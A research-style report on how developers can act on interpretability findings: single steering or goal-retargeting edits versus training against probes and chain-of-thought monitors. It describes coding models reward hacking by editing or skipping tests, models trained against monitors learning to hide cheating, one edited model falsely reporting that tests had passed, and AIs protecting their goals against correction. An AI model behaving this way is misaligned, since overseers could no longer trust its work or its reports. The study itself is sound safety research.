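# One-shot interpretability-guided edits versus training against interpretability signals

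## Two ways to act on what an interpretability tool finds

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, contains billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets these weights, and the finished model comes with no readable explanation of why it works. Interpretability tools provide part of that explanation, and they sometimes reveal something the developers do not want, such as a sign that the model is about to cheat on a task.

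After an interpretability tool finds a problem in a model, developers can edit the model once, directly where the tool found the problem, or they can keep training it until the tool no longer detects the problem. A well-known risk of continued training is that the problem remains but the tool can no longer detect it. It is much less clear how far a single edit avoids this risk.

### A coding model that cheats on its tests

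Suppose developers have trained a model to write software. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The developers then fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the grader is usually a set of tests, which are short programs that run the model's code and check the answers.

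A model can pass tests without writing working code, for example by deleting the test that fails or by writing a program that recognises the test's inputs and prints the expected outputs. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn reward is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes two hacks that affected nearly all of one model's training environments before staff noticed and patched them.

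OpenAI's staff caught such cheating with a chain-of-thought monitor, a second language model that read the coding model's actions and the reasoning it wrote out before its answer (its chain of thought). The monitor worked well, partly because the coding model often stated its plan explicitly ("Let's hack"). But written reasoning is an incomplete record. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers artificially strengthened a model's internal pattern linked to desperation. The model then cheated more often on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

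That is the case for looking at activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. At each word and each layer of the network they form a long list of numbers, a vector *h*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from that vector. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers fit the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* using runs in which the model cheated and runs in which it did not. They choose *w* so that the two groups get different scores. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations.

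Such probes can be very accurate. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, assembled 173,561 labelled coding attempts by a small model instructed to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Their best probe using only activations reached an AUROC of 0.987 when ranking cheating attempts against honest ones on the same problem (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It added about three milliseconds of computing time. A probe can also produce a score before the model finishes its response. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found that the signal often appears early in the reasoning, although in one of their three model families it grew towards the end.

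Suppose a probe flags the coding model as intending to cheat. The probe has detected a pattern that accompanied cheating in the labelled examples, which doesn't establish intent. The pattern might be an intention, a cause of one, or a by-product. The probe's accuracy also depends on which examples were labelled as cheating. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on cheats that had succeeded, some detectors did far worse than chance at identifying attempts to cheat in general, with an AUROC as low as 0.133. A probe is a proxy for what its developers care about, and the two can differ before anyone optimises anything.

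### Changing the model once

The first response is a one-shot edit. A person changes the internal pattern by editing the model's weights or activations once, and nobody uses the detector's reading to change the model again. A common form is steering, which adds or subtracts a fixed direction in the activations each time the model runs, without changing the weights.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in any of them. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave them a direction for "this task is going badly". They then gave one of the models a coding task with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass. Without the edit, the model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction, at a quarter of the overall size of the activations,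 reduced cheating to 39% and left general capabilities largely stable. At half the size, cheating fell to zero because the edit had removed the model's ability to recognize its own failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even straight after a message that they had failed.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, stay closer to the running example, because they steer along the same direction that serves as their probe. One of their methods is a cap. Write *v* for the direction, scaled to length one, and *p* for how far the activations extend along it. The cap replaces *h* with

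*h* − max(0, *p* − τ) *v*

so that activations below the threshold τ stay untouched and anything above it comes down to τ. They report a significant drop in reward hacking without a correspondingly large cost in capability, and they deliberately avoid training against the monitor.

After the cap, *p* cannot exceed τ at that layer, whatever the model goes on to do. The cap itself lowers the probe's reading, so the drop is not evidence that the model has stopped cheating. To check whether it has, the developers have to count actual cheats or use a held-out detector, which is a monitor that nobody has used to train or choose the model.

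Both edits target a habit. More ambitious proposals target the model's goal representation, the internal pattern (if there is one) that encodes what the model is trying to bring about.

### Putting the probe's score into the training objective

In the second response the probe becomes part of the grader. Jiang and colleagues did this with the reward

reward = *R* − λψ

where *R* is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training then repeats the same small step hundreds or thousands of times: sample some attempts, compute their rewards, and adjust the weights in favour of the better ones.

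If λ is 2 and the probe outputs 1 for a cheat it catches and 0 for everything else, an honest solution that passes the tests earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. A cheat that passes the tests earns −1 if it triggers the probe and 1 if it does not. The penalty therefore discourages cheating that the probe detects, but undetected cheating still earns as much as an honest solution.

So the same updates can remove the behaviour or hide it. In the second case, called obfuscation, the unwanted behaviour persists but the monitor no longer detects it. This can happen even if the model isn't scheming. If random variation in the model's attempts produces cheats that the monitor scores slightly lower, those attempts get more reward, and training makes them more common.

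Both outcomes occurred in the work of Jiang and colleagues. Strong penalties from their activation probe reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the probe stayed accurate as the model changed. They also tried a cruder penalty from a detector based on the words in the finished code. By the 240th update, that detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating code, the detector scored 339 of 344 cheats as innocent, and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions in training. An activation probe held out of that run's training still flagged 96% of the cheats. These runs lasted at most 360 updates on one small model, so they don't show whether the activation probe would remain accurate under much longer training.

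### Goodhart's law

The general problem predates modern AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin to Strathern.

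*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four different failures that the law covers, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Each has a counterpart in the coding example.

- **Regressional.** The measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the best scores also chooses for error. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall people, some of whom play badly. Someone who picks models by low probe scores gets some honest models and some that the probe misreads.
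- **Extremal.** Hard optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the measure was any good. Researchers fit a probe to one version of a model, and after thousands of updates they have a rather different model.
- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together, but moving the measure does not move the goal. If the pattern is only a by-product of cheating, suppressing it leaves the cheating alone.
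- **Adversarial.** Another agent with aims of its own exploits the measure. Here that would be a model that knows about the probe and acts to get past it.

A one-shot edit is still vulnerable to some of these failures. The causal failure can ruin it completely, and the model that misread its failing tests looks like a case of the extremal failure, since the edit had pushed its activations far from their normal values. The main reason for hope about single edits is that they can avoid the regressional failure, which requires selecting among candidates by the probe's reading. Someone who makes one edit and keeps it regardless has made no such selection.

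Goodhart's law also doesn't specify how harmful over-optimising a measure will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long-tailed discrepancies, where very large gaps are not so rare, favour the strong form. For a probe, a very large gap is a model that cheats constantly but scores near zero. Only experiments can show whether training can reach such models.

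### A warning and a rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this reasoning to AI in June 2022. In point 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that developers who optimise against a detector of unaligned thoughts (those contrary to what the developers want) partly get more aligned thoughts and partly get unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concludes that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He does not say how large either effect is relative to the other.

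In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that developers may train a model on its final output but should never train on the process that produced the output, or on the technique they use to inspect that process. They rely on that technique to learn when the model is misbehaving. He was responding to OpenAI's finding that a model penalised for its written reasoning kept cheating and hid its intent. Mowshowitz adds that fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to discover than not cheating, so light pressure tends to produce honesty, while heavy pressure produces concealment.

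Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticises the rule in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. In his view, the choice depends on facts that nobody has yet established. He thinks the strongest argument for the rule is that it preserves interpretability as a held-out detector, but he doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to do that job. A commenter on his post replied that developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning and activations behind it, while those who train on activations have nothing deeper left to check. That point seems sound but incomplete, as Nanda answers that internals allow many kinds of detector and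 that breaking one need not break the rest.

Leaving the model alone is not a safe default either. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes a dilemma in which training on the signal may select for deception that is harder to detect, while ignoring it leaves known misbehaviour in place. A single edit is attractive because it might avoid both problems.

### Where a single edit stands

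Mowshowitz's rule, read strictly, also forbids the single edit. He counts any use of a monitor's information that affects any model as optimisation pressure, and says the danger grows as such uses accumulate. He quotes a fable by the researcher Davidad in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks all training signals, and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. Selection pressure is the degree to which a process favours models that pass a test, whether or not they have the property the test is meant to detect. OpenAI had the same worry about its own staff, who might have been nudging the model towards hacks the monitor could not find by patching only the hacks it had flagged. They had no evidence that this had happened.

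On this view the difference between the two responses is one of quantity. This leaves open whether a single edit really escapes the problem that affects training against a detector and, if it does, when repeated edits bring the problem back. For example, the developers might edit the coding model, check the probe, find the score still high, and try different edits until the score is low. Although each edit is small and deliberate, the developers are searching for a model that scores low on the probe, as a training algorithm would, but more slowly.

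The evidence includes conceptual arguments, mostly from people who want to set a model's goal in one step. Experiments that trained models against monitors of the chain of thought or the activations show how much training pressure it takes to produce obfuscation. Experiments with single edits test whether an edit removes the behaviour or only the tool's reading of it. There is less evidence on repeated edits, so this report relies partly on a calculation. AI developers have also published some details of how they use internal signals when training their own models.

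## Arguments for setting a model's goal with a single edit

The edits described so far suppress a habit. Several researchers have proposed a more ambitious edit that sets the model's goal. If a coding model's overriding goal were to give users the program they asked for, cheating on the tests would no longer help it achieve that goal, and developers would not have to find and suppress every kind of cheating separately.

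These proposals are plans for future AI systems, mostly ones that pursue goals more persistently than a chatbot does, and they depend heavily on how such systems turn out to work internally. They address inner alignment, the difficulty of getting a model to adopt the intended goal. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A model whose code passes its tests might be aiming to write working code or only to pass tests. Outer alignment is the separate difficulty of deciding which goal would be safe to give the model.

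### Choosing among concepts the model already has

The shortest proposal is "Just Retarget the Search", which the alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It needs two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners arrive at roughly the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. If that is right, a capable model will contain a concept close to what its developers want, such as "what the user intends". The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search process, a part of the network that can take in any of a wide range of goals and work out a plan for each. Developers with very good interpretability tools would then take three steps:

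1. Find the internal concept that matches the goal they want.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it plans towards that concept.

Wentworth claims that setting a model's goal directly eliminates the inner alignment problem, because developers no longer have to reward behaviour and hope the right goal forms. He does not claim that it solves outer alignment, and he would not want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He expects the first step to involve writing a description in the model's internal language more than picking out a ready-made concept. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express that way than "human values".

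Wentworth's well-known argument for setting a goal by hand describes repeated edits, not a single one. He thinks developers would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, starting when it is only partly formed, to avoid ending up with a misaligned AI before they make the edit. Developers who overwrite the goal on a fixed schedule are not choosing between models by a detector's reading, but training continues between the edits. Each edit would remove the goals that the tool can find and leave the ones it misses, so the remaining goals would increasingly be ones the tool can't detect. The later calculation on repeated edits addresses how fast that could happen.

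Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the human brain, proposed a related edit in 2023 and reconsidered it in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The system he has in mind has two learned parts. A world model produces thoughts, including possible plans, and a critic gives each thought a value that determines whether the system acts on it. As a first approximation, the value is a weighted sum over the concepts in the thought:

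value = *v*₁*c*₁ + *v*₂*c*₂ + *v*₃*c*₃ + …

Here *c*₁ measures how strongly the thought involves concept 1, and *v*₁ is the value the system assigns to that concept. Suppose the coding model worked this way, with a value of 5 on "the tests pass" and 1 on "the user gets a working program". A plan to delete the failing test involves only the first concept and scores 5. An honest plan that fixes the program but leaves a faulty test failing involves only the second and scores 1, so the model cheats. If the developers change that 1 to 100, the honest plan scores 100 and the model chooses it, without being trained on examples of honesty.

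Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as an example target. Developers would find the concept inside the system and give it an extremely high value. They would then switch off the algorithm that updates the values or, more realistically, restrict it so that this value can never fade and no other can rival it. He compares the result to a person who comes to love the moon after hearing someone they idolise praise it. That person might start collecting moon-themed cards and would certainly oppose a plan to blow the moon up, although nobody taught them either reaction.

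The two plans differ in what they assume about the AI. Byrnes expects programmers to write the division between beliefs and desires into the system's code, so his plan does not depend on a search process emerging from training. Wentworth expects one large learned structure that mixes beliefs and desires together. Current language models look more like what Wentworth expects, which makes it harder to find what to edit.

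An AI's own intentions may also be especially hard to read, as Byrnes points out in a comment on Wentworth's post. Researchers can find a model's concept of dishonesty in other people by showing it stories about liars and recording which activations appear. But to find its representation of "I am being honest now", they would need examples of moments when the model really is being honest, and they can't identify those from its behaviour alone. This matters for the coding model because its developers care about one of its own intentions.

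Seth Herd grouped the two plans in 2024 under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". He added a third, in which developers build an agent around a language model and write its main goal into its instructions. Herd's argument for all three is that selecting a concept is easier than building one out of rewards. He imagines explaining kindness to an alien without a shared language. A person could show it many examples of kind acts and hope it draws the right conclusion, or read its mind and signal when it thinks of kindness.

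A reader of Herd's proposal objected that reinforcement learning may do much the same thing, since a model already trained on vast amounts of text could respond to rewards by selecting a concept it already has. That seems plausible for language models, but rewards favour whichever concept fits them best. In the coding example, they favour "the tests pass" over "the user gets a working program" whenever the two conflict, while a person who inspects the concepts can choose the second.

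### Why an edit gives a model nothing to game

The proposals suggest roughly this argument about deception. A model comes to hide a goal from a detector when some process favours versions of the model that the detector misses. A single edit involves no such process. So if the tool read the model correctly and the part developers changed governs what the model pursues, the edited model will pursue the new goal and the tool will be as reliable as before.

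The claim that an edit applies no selection pressure is the strongest part. Write θ for all of the model's weights. Training against a probe repeats the update

θ(*t*+1) = θ(*t*) + η *g*(*t*)

where η is a small step size and *g*(*t*) is a direction that depends on how the probe scored the current model's attempts. An attempt that slips past the probe changes *g*, and through it the next version of the model. A single edit is

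θ(new) = θ(old) + Δ

where the developers work out Δ from a reading of the old model. The tool's reading of the new model appears nowhere in the formula, so a new model that happens to fool the tool gains nothing by it.

This holds only if the developers stop. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that, if retargeting a trained model proved too hard, developers could use the tool to check its goal, restart training with different settings if the goal was wrong, and repeat until the tool showed the right one. No single training run uses the tool's reading as a reward, but the scheme still selects for models that pass the tool's test.

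The premise that the reading is correct is much weaker. A single edit adds no pressure to hide, but it doesn't remove any concealment that already exists. Earlier training might have penalised an openly expressed aim and left a disguised version behind. A model that understands its situation might also conceal its goals deliberately. And a tool can be wrong even when the model is hiding nothing, for example by labelling a concept "what the user intends" when it is closer to "what the user will approve of". The two concepts are very similar in most of the situations researchers would use to tell them apart.

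In each case the edit would appear to work. The developers would attach the model's planning to the concept they had identified, and the tool would show that it was attached, just as a probe's reading falls after activations are capped, whether or not the model stops cheating. Training against a detector can make a good detector bad over many updates, while a single edit depends entirely on how good the detector was at the start. Developers could respond by running their tools from the beginning of training, to catch a goal as it forms, before the model can disguise it. That makes the first reading more trustworthy, but developers would be making another edit each time they acted on a later one.

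### The timing condition

Byrnes's plan requires developers to make the edit after the AI has learned the concept they want to promote, since they cannot attach a high value to something the AI doesn't represent. They must also make it before the AI is both willing and able to undermine the edit, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or obscuring its thoughts. Byrnes hopes that the AI will understand the concept well before it can resist, but he doesn't know whether it will. In his comment on Wentworth's post, he lists getting safely through the early period, before the AI has learned the concepts it is meant to pursue, as an open problem that a good sandbox (an isolated testing environment) might solve. Developers could also have the system learn at first only by predicting data, without taking actions. Herd is more confident that developers can stop in time, because neural networks'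 abilities have tended to grow fairly predictably during training.

The window matters because a capable AI has a reason to protect whatever goals it currently has. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of a man in the middle of a years-long project to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he would stop working on the project. An AI with goals for the distant future would resist changes to them for the same reason. Byrnes calls this a very strong default rather than a certainty, since people do sometimes welcome changes in what they want.

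An AI's tendency to protect its current goal helps developers if they make the edit early enough and pick the right goal, but if they make the edit late, the AI will protect its old goal instead.

But editing early means pointing the AI at a cruder concept. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) argues that a system represents things only as precisely as its training objective requires, so even if it has a concept that corresponds to what people care about, that concept could be very fuzzy. Wentworth similarly thinks the AI should be competent enough to cope when its understanding of the world changes, since the target may otherwise stop making sense. Developers who wait for a sharper concept, however, risk the AI resisting the edit. Retargeting throughout training, as Wentworth suggests, would ease this trade-off, but it would no longer be a single edit.

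Part of the timing condition looks easier to meet for language models. They learn from human text before developers train them to act as agents, so they can have a usable concept, such as cheating on a test, before they have much practice pursuing goals. It is harder to judge whether the concept is precise enough.

### Whether there is a search process to retarget

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind called retargeting an interesting baseline but gave two reasons for preferring more complicated schemes. He doubted that the systems people care about would contain a search process that developers could retarget. He also said that retargeting is useless until interpretability tools are very good, whereas other methods benefit even from poor ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and a tool that only shows which neurons are active might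 let one demonstrate that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

Shah doubted the assumption about search for two reasons. First, it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, which nobody understands well, so he gave it a low probability from the outset. Second, search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans. Changing the goal used for the final choice would not change the proposals.

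Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing search as guessing and checking, when efficient search methods do something else. His example was A\*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. At each step, A\* explores the point *n* with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the length of the route so far and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that tells the algorithm where to look first. A general way to produce one is to solve an easier version of the problem. In a maze, the easier version ignores the walls, and the answer is the straight-line distance to the exit. Someone who moves the exit has to change the endpoint in that calculation, but not the rule.

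Wentworth concludes from this that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he describes a person planning a trip to the grocery store. The person has a dozen stores to choose from but few free hours, so it makes sense to choose the time first and then whichever store is closest. For someone that busy, starting with the calendar would work just as well for planning a meeting or a holiday.

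Shah was not yet persuaded, and asked where in the model this search would be. If the whole AI were one big search towards a single fixed goal, he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. If search were instead a subroutine that the AI used for one subproblem after another, the important part would be whatever chose the subproblems. Wentworth said he had in mind something like the subroutine, with a planner that calls itself to solve smaller problems. He said developers should retarget only the outermost call. In the coding model, that would mean changing the overall aim of the task and letting the model set its own smaller aims, such as finding the bug. Shah accepted that a trained model could be built this way, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail if it was. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills specific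 to their training, with search in a minor role.

They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah did not expect this to be easy, even with full access to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people take on unfamiliar tasks all the time. He added that the result would be single-minded in a way that normal humans are not, and conceded that most people mostly act on ready-made habits.

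Another commenter illustrated the point about specialised skills with the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a general search with rules of thumb for judging who is likely to win. If someone gave it the goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but the rules of thumb would be useless and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. An edited AI might therefore lose out to unedited rivals. Others replied that the most dangerous systems will be the most general ones, and that if retargeting tools exist, developers could use them on every relevant system and accept some inefficiency.

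Apart from possible inefficiency, the coding model may keep proposing tricks for passing tests after the edit if it learned them during reinforcement learning, because they belong to the part that proposes plans. A planner with the new goal should reject these tricks when it examines them, but a model that acts largely on habit won't examine every step. The obvious remedy is more training to replace the old habits, but the developers would then be shaping the model with rewards again.

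In 2022 there was little evidence about which picture fits real networks. Wentworth argued that training favours compact solutions, because when a solution fixes fewer weights, more settings of the remaining weights work equally well. One general planner is more compact than a large collection of special routines. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the follow-up post, said that the argument about heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting search to emerge, but he rejected the argument about compactness. He reasoned that if training strongly favoured compact solutions, researchers should be able to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about 2 before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of 2 would already be a lot of unused freedom, and that this freedom might be spread across combinations of weights,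 so that nobody could simply delete it.

Vendrov also noted that a planner that calls itself suits networks that can loop, while the transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each word through a fixed number of layers. His objection is weaker for models that write out a long chain of thought, since they read their own earlier output and can loop as many times as needed. *Searching for Search* (2022) raises the more basic problem that researchers had no clear definition of search and very little idea which algorithms a network would learn. The experiments on single edits, covered later, are a more direct test.

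### Updating an AI's desires too much or too little

Even if the edit works and the AI now wants what the developers chose, they still have to decide whether its desires should keep changing. By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about his own plan because of this question.

In the brain-like AI that he describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, one algorithm keeps the AI's beliefs up to date and another adjusts its desires to match the rewards it receives. A common form of the second is temporal difference learning:

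*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the value that the AI currently places on a situation *s*, *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight. The bracket measures how much better things went than the AI predicted, and the learning rate α sets how much its desires change in response, so they stop changing when α is zero.

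Byrnes calls this adjustment "sculpting". Too much sculpting makes the AI's desires fit the reward too closely, including its loopholes. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AI can score highly by kidnapping people's families to force them to give good ratings. A one-time edit that freezes the AI's desires allows no sculpting. This stops the AI from learning to exploit the reward, but also stops the reward from correcting the edit's mistakes.

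Byrnes doubts that there is a good moment to freeze an AI, when it has learned for a while and its desires are about right. An AI that gets into trouble for misleading people could learn "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". He thinks it would learn the bad version first, since getting caught immediately affects how people react. In that case its desires would be wrong from the first update, and stopping early wouldn't help. He has more hope for limits that block particular kinds of update in particular situations.

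Byrnes's main worry about freezing desires is what he calls concept extrapolation. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that shifts as the AI learns more and thinks of new possibilities. These associations usually agree, but they can conflict in unfamiliar cases. His example is an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom an AI could talk out of their faith. Doing so fits some of what people mean by being helpful and conflicts with the rest. A person in the AI's place would keep thinking and consulting their own moral reactions until they reached a view. An AI with a frozen value attached to an old concept has no such reactions to consult. It might settle the matter more or less at random, or form new concepts to which no value is attached and become indifferent.

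He argues that people tend to underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is partly another term for "good". When people ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they use all their moral judgement to decide whether it seems good to them, so the concept seems to extend smoothly to any case. The edit gives the AI only the bundle of associations, without the judgement that people use to extend the concept.

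One response is that language models already give sensible answers about whether odd science-fiction scenarios are good for people. Byrnes replies that these scenarios are not really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A commenter countered that Anthropic's Claude Opus models can reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, and that humans also get much of their morality from culture rather than instinct. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way and was still considering it. This exchange somewhat weakens his case against single edits, at least for systems that learned from human writing.

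He also considers giving the AI a goal precise enough to survive any change in its understanding. The goal would have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help society withstand other, misaligned AIs. He knows of no concept that meets all of these conditions. He leans towards thinking a failure would be blatant and severe, but says this is an impression without a crisp argument behind it.

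Concept extrapolation involves no concealment, so better protection against obfuscation would not prevent it. A detector could correctly show that the AI is still pursuing the concept its developers chose, even though that concept has come to mean something they would never have accepted. The risk is smaller for a coding model whose weights stay fixed after the edit, since it learns less, but it can still encounter cases nobody foresaw. Developers who notice the drift will want to correct it with another edit.

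### Interpretability in training when beliefs and desires are separate

If a single edit leaves a model's desires too rigid, developers might want to keep adjusting them using a signal from inside the model, which Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz warned against. Byrnes thinks their argument is entirely right for straightforward training of language models, but he argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that a different design could escape the most obvious form of the problem.

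His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see or hear. The brain's reward system must therefore be responding to a belief, so evolution built something like a probe into the training signal. Yet people do not simply lose the ability to recognise suffering to avoid the bad feeling.

Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In an AI built the same way, if a probe lowers the reward whenever it detects the belief "this plan deceives the user", the AI will want such plans less. The lower reward doesn't directly change how the AI represents deception, because its beliefs are updated only by errors in predicting the world, and an AI that misunderstood deception would predict people badly. In a language model, the same weights hold both beliefs and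 desires, so an update that makes deception less attractive can also make it harder for the probe to detect.

Byrnes later corrected his argument. The design does not directly create deceptive plans that evade the probe, but if the AI happens to try one, it will earn more reward than a deceptive plan that triggers the probe, and the AI will tend to repeat it. A plan that only partly evades the probe could also earn partial reward, leading the AI step by step towards full evasion. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model, because the reward cannot freely reshape the AI's beliefs. He also admits that the human version is imperfect, since people often find ways to avoid feeling compassion.

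The separation would also help with single edits. If developers could change what an AI wants without disturbing how it represents the world, a probe that reads its beliefs should still work after the edit. Language models are not designed with this separation. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested creating it with gradient routing, which restricts the weights that a given training signal can change. Rewards from interpretability tools would then change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter did not know whether such weights exist in a language model, whether developers would have to build in the separation during pretraining, or whether training would still defeat the tool in a more roundabout way.

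## Experiments that trained models against monitors of their written reasoning

Byrnes's design has not been built, but researchers can train today's language models in the way Yudkowsky warned about and count how often the trained models cheat. Many of these experiments monitor the chain of thought, because a second language model can read it without a fitted probe. Like activations, the chain of thought comes between the task and the answer, so training against a monitor of it is a reasonable first test of what happens when a detector's output is part of the reward.

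### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

OpenAI's warning about penalising written reasoning is based on two experiments by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). In the first, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time was learning to add features to software so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker programmer, read each attempt and judged whether the model had tried to hack the tests, but the researchers did not train the model against these judgments.

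OpenAI's staff later patched two widespread hacks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could count them with a simple search. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when given the model's reasoning and actions, and 60% when given the actions alone. The gap was wider for the first hack, at 93% against 40%.

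The detection rate also depends on which model reads the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught only 12% of the same hacks when given the reasoning, partly because it often gave no verdict. A text search finds only known hacks, so the 95% figure doesn't show how many unknown ones GPT-4o missed.

### Light and heavy training against the monitor

For the second experiment, the researchers needed a reliable way to count cheating. They trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task and left it able to edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they had undone the model's changes to them. This time GPT-4o read only the chain of thought.

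When trained without any penalty, the model soon learned to rewrite the tests because this was easier than writing the program. This was plainly visible in its written reasoning, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every instance.

The researchers then added the monitor to the reward. An attempt earned 1 if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag it, and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the penalised model wrote more honest solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. With further training it learned to cheat at a significant rate, though still less than the unpenalised model, and the share of its cheats that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The reward rule never changed, so "light" and "heavy" optimisation here mean earlier and later in the same kind of run.

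OpenAI published an example from each model. The unpenalised model writes that it can define a function that skips every test, then adds it. The penalised model begins "Nothing problematic here", discusses for several paragraphs where a counter might be going wrong, and then deletes the check on that counter from the test, with a comment about adjusting the expectation.

The penalised model cheated fewer times than the other model, but the researchers knew this only because they had built the trap. If they had relied on the monitor alone, the model would have appeared to have stopped cheating. They could have ended training before the model began hiding its cheating if they had known when that would happen, but developers usually have no independent way to detect this outside such a trap.

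Baker and colleagues also compared training with filtering. In the filtered version, a model made up to 32 attempts at a task, and the first one the monitor accepted became its answer. The monitor was used only to select an attempt, not to change the model's weights. From about a quarter of the way through training, more and more cheats from the penalised model got past the filter, while the rate for the unpenalised model stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the unpenalised model often used up all 32 attempts without producing one the monitor accepted.

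The reward rule may have made matters worse, because an honest failure and a detected cheat both earned 0. Write *p* for the chance that an honest attempt passes and *q* for the chance that a cheating attempt passes without alerting the monitor. Honesty then earns *p* on average and cheating earns *q*. On a task the model can solve only 1% of the time, a cheat that escapes detection one time in ten earns ten times as much as trying properly. If a detected cheat instead cost *c*, and cheats always passed the tests, cheating would earn

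*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*

on average. With *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 1 that is −0.8, so the model would do better to fail honestly, and might give up cheating before it stumbled on a version the monitor misses. The larger penalty has a cost, though. It doubles the gap in reward between detected and undetected cheats, so training would favour undetected ones more strongly if they did turn up. Baker and colleagues tested only the first rule. Jiang and colleagues, whose penalties took the second form, got honest code with one detector and hidden cheating with another.

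### How far the result applies to production training

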